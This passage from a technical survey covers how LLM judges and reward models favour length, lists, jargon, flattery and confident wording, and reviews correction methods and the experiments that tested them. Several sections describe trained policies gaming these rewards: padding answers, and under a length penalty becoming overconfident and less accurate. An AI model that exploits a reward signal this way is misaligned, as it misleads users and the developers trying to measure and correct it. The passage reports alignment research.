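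The method removes everything associated with length, including any useful content a longer answer adds. It also corrects a model's overall win rate rather than individual verdicts, so it can't be applied directly to preference labels. A developer who wants length-neutral labels has to change the judge or the reward.

### What a panel averages out

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Suppose judge $j$'s score for an answer is off by $b+e_j$, where $b$ is a bias that all the judges share and $e_j$ is that judge's own error. The average of $n$ judges is off by

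$$b+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_j$$

If the individual errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. This variance shrinks as the panel grows, but $b$ stays the same.

The same happens with majority votes. If five judges are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently, the majority is right on 94%. Now suppose that 10% of pairs contain a padded answer that all five judges wrongly choose. On the other pairs they err independently, and each judge is still right on 80% of all pairs. The majority is then right on 89%, and adding more such judges cannot raise this above 90%. Padding accounts for half of each judge's errors and about nine tenths of the panel's. A developer who replaced one judge with the panel would see agreement rise by nine points, but the policy could still earn as much reward as before by padding its answers.

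Real judges' errors aren't necessarily independent, even when the judges come from different companies, as the preference leakage results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 suggested. Soumik also cites work by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which adding more agents amplified some biases.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favouring length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, keeping the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these new pairs and examples from Chatbot Arena.

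Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

The results behind these averages differ by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. Every new training pair put the feature in the losing answer, so retraining lowered both rates and left them below the human rates. Noise in the human votes also limited how far disagreement on length and flattery could fall.

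*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers twelve biases and reports larger effects. GPT-4o wrote additional rejected answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed a biasing feature, such as confidence or citations. The researchers trained judges and reward models on these answers, then tested how often adding such a feature turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Model trained | Correct verdicts reversed, ordinary training | Correct verdicts reversed, training on biased examples | Accuracy before adding the bias | Accuracy after adding the bias |
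|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 20.7% | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 33.3% | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 31.2% | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The last two columns are for the models trained on biased examples. These models became more accurate when the researchers added the biasing features, which is a warning sign because a neutral judge should do about equally well with or without them. For most of the biases tested, the feature appears in the worse answer, as it did in training, so a judge can gain accuracy by treating it as evidence against an answer. Such a judge would wrongly penalise a correct answer that includes citations.

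Both studies measured the retrained judges or reward models, not policies trained with them.

### Editing activations inside the judge

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. Two studies traced judges' biases to particular directions or components within these activations. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector and $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction of length 1 associated with answer length, a researcher can remove that direction by replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with

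$$\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Mukherjee and Sitaram edited activations in 41 judges. Removing the activation direction associated with length changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced position bias by 51% on others.

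However, removing the length direction didn't improve agreement with human labels, so a judge can stop using length and still be unable to choose the better answer. The study also found that a direction taken from one judge could shift another judge's scores, which is another reason to expect judges on a panel to share biases.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied judges that score one answer at a time. They left each answer's content unchanged but added cues, such as a note that 87% of earlier reviewers had found it unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. Adding the corresponding direction to the judge's activations lowered scores without any note, and subtracting it brought scores for answers with a note nearly back to normal. Random directions of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

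Xu and colleagues present this as a test of what causes the bias, not as a correction. The activations may be more useful for finding unreliable verdicts. Given two scores, one that a cue had lowered and one that it hadn't, a simple predictor based on the activations picked out the lowered score 82% of the time on three benchmarks not used in training, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A developer could send the verdicts most likely to be affected to human raters. Both the test and the predictor require access to the judge's internals, which outside users of commercial models don't have.

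### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to a policy when developers correct its reward for length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model and the reward

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in }y}{100}$$

They ran the experiment four times at each value of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). When $\lambda$ is 8, an answer gains 8 points for being 100 tokens shorter. This is a strong penalty, since in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* the same reward model scored chosen answers only about 9 points above rejected ones on average.

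| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the model became much less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused both changes.

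Lamparth and colleagues think the policy found another way to earn reward. Dropping expressions of doubt saves tokens and can raise the score, because reward models tend to favour confident answers. This fits the rise in confidence better than the 15-point fall in accuracy, which may have happened because the model had less room to work out an answer. Either way, the penalty did harm that a measure of length couldn't detect.

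Flattery could increase in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty might favour them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to users.

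### Why tests on fixed answers can't detect a relocated bias

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from relocating it. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of test answers, a reward, a correction that removes the reward for length, and a measure of true quality. Any test on these answers, such as accuracy or a win rate, depends only on their scores, features and true quality.
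2. Change only the starting model for training. The test results stay the same, because the test answers are the same.
3. The trained policy does change, because training reweights the starting model's own answers.
4. There are four starting models for which the same correction produces four different outcomes. Since the test results are identical in all four cases, they can't reveal which outcome will occur.

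The proof uses a simplified setting in which the features of answers follow bell curves and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. If $g$ is the weight on length, removing it changes the trained policy's average for any other feature $\phi$ by

$$-\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(\text{length},\phi)$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_0$ is the covariance among the starting model's answers. If its shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident. The four outcomes depend on how length is related to quality and confidence:

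| Longer answers from the starting model are | Quality after the correction | Confidence after the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | Rises | Unchanged | Bias removed |
| Worse, and less confident | Rises | Rises | Improvement with a new bias |
| Better, and less confident | Falls | Rises | Bias relocated |
| Better, and equally confident | Falls | Unchanged | Overcorrection |

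The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. A developer could estimate these relationships in advance using test answers from the starting model, but standard benchmarks for reward models use answers from other models.

Tests that check only how answers are ranked also miss any correction that shrinks all the differences between rewards but keeps the answers in the same order. Shrinking the differences acts like a larger $\beta$, so the policy moves less from its starting point. A bias may then seem smaller only because training had less effect.

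A developer can distinguish the four outcomes by training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then comparing the quality and other features of their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough, but the proof is short because they define the outcomes by the same measurements. The hard part is measuring true quality and deciding which features to track. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two starting models of different origins. A short training run is enough. Instead of training, a developer can also have each starting model write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. The bias could still move to a feature that nobody measured.

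### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had reported enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two that the researchers retested. Another twelve improved the trained policy, but their developers hadn't measured the other features needed to rule out a new bias. For the remaining thirteen, nobody had measured the policy's true quality. Some of these methods may work well despite the missing evidence.

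One of the two retested methods adjusts rewards to remove their correlation with length. Across all questions in AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of this correlation in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them this negative correlation with length was larger in size than the original correlation. On school maths problems, all five gave higher rewards to longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before the adjustment.

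The correlation between reward and length can be close to zero across all questions but strong among answers to the same question, because some questions need longer answers than others. The correlation within each question matters more, since training compares answers to the same question. When the researchers used the adjusted rewards to select the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate rose in two cases and fell in two. In one case, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

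### What a human-labelled calibration set can fix

A calibration set is a sample of answers rated by both the judge and people. Its simplest use is to correct an average. Suppose a judge prefers a new model in 58% of 10,000 comparisons. People also vote on 400 of them and prefer the new model in 51%, while the judge prefers it in 57% of the same 400. The judge's rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

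The correction removes the judge's average bias but adds little precision. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human votes alone. The correction also doesn't show which of the judge's individual verdicts were wrong, which a developer needs to know to use them as training labels.

Human labels can improve individual verdicts if the judge's errors follow a pattern. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a judge's activations which answer people prefer. On the adversarial LLMBar questions, the probe matched human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both answer orders. Some of this gain came from learning that the shorter answer is usually the preferred one on these questions, since a classifier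 given only length reached about 80%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%.

The probe helped much less on ordinary preferences. Compared with averaging over both orders, it gained one point on votes from Chatbot Arena and lost two on human preferences for helpful and harmless dialogue. The information was also specific to each benchmark, so a probe fitted on one set of questions may not work on another, or on the answers a policy writes later in training.

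Retraining a judge on human labels can make it less accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned Mistral Small 24B on 3,349 human labels, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. A probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3%. The fine-tuned judge's accuracy fell on safety questions and rose slightly on the rest. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a standard training recipe without adjusting it, so a more careful attempt might do better.

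The quality of the labels also limits calibration. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same mental-health responses with a shared rubric. Their consistency was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches. Calibrating a judge to one of these psychiatrists would make it disagree more with the others.

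### Mixing human and AI labels

Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does little to remove a bias. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, people chose the list in 45% of pairs, the judge chose it in 60%, and a policy trained only on the judge's labels wrote lists 98% of the time. If one label in ten is human, the combined labels favour lists 58.5% of the time and the policy still writes them 97% of the time. Even with equal numbers of human and AI labels, it writes lists 73% of the time. More than two thirds of the labels would have to be human before the combined labels stopped favouring lists.

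Developers can instead divide the labelling by subject, as Bai and colleagues did when they used human labels only for helpfulness. This keeps the judge's errors out of the human-labelled part but doesn't correct them in the rest.

A third option is to use the human labels to correct the AI labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pairs with a judge's verdicts, with a probe trained on human labels, and with the human labels themselves. They then trained small policies with DPO on each version and tested how well they matched human preferences on new pairs:

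| Benchmark (1.5-billion-parameter policy) | Judge's labels | Probe's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |

On LLMBar, the probe's labels closed about 90% of the gap between the judge's labels and human ones. But the test had only 80 pairs, and the policy may have learned mainly to prefer shorter answers, which usually win on that benchmark. Length may also explain the 2.5-point gain on RewardBench 2, where a classifier that uses only length is right 96% of the time. The experiment didn't test whether people preferred the trained policies' answers.
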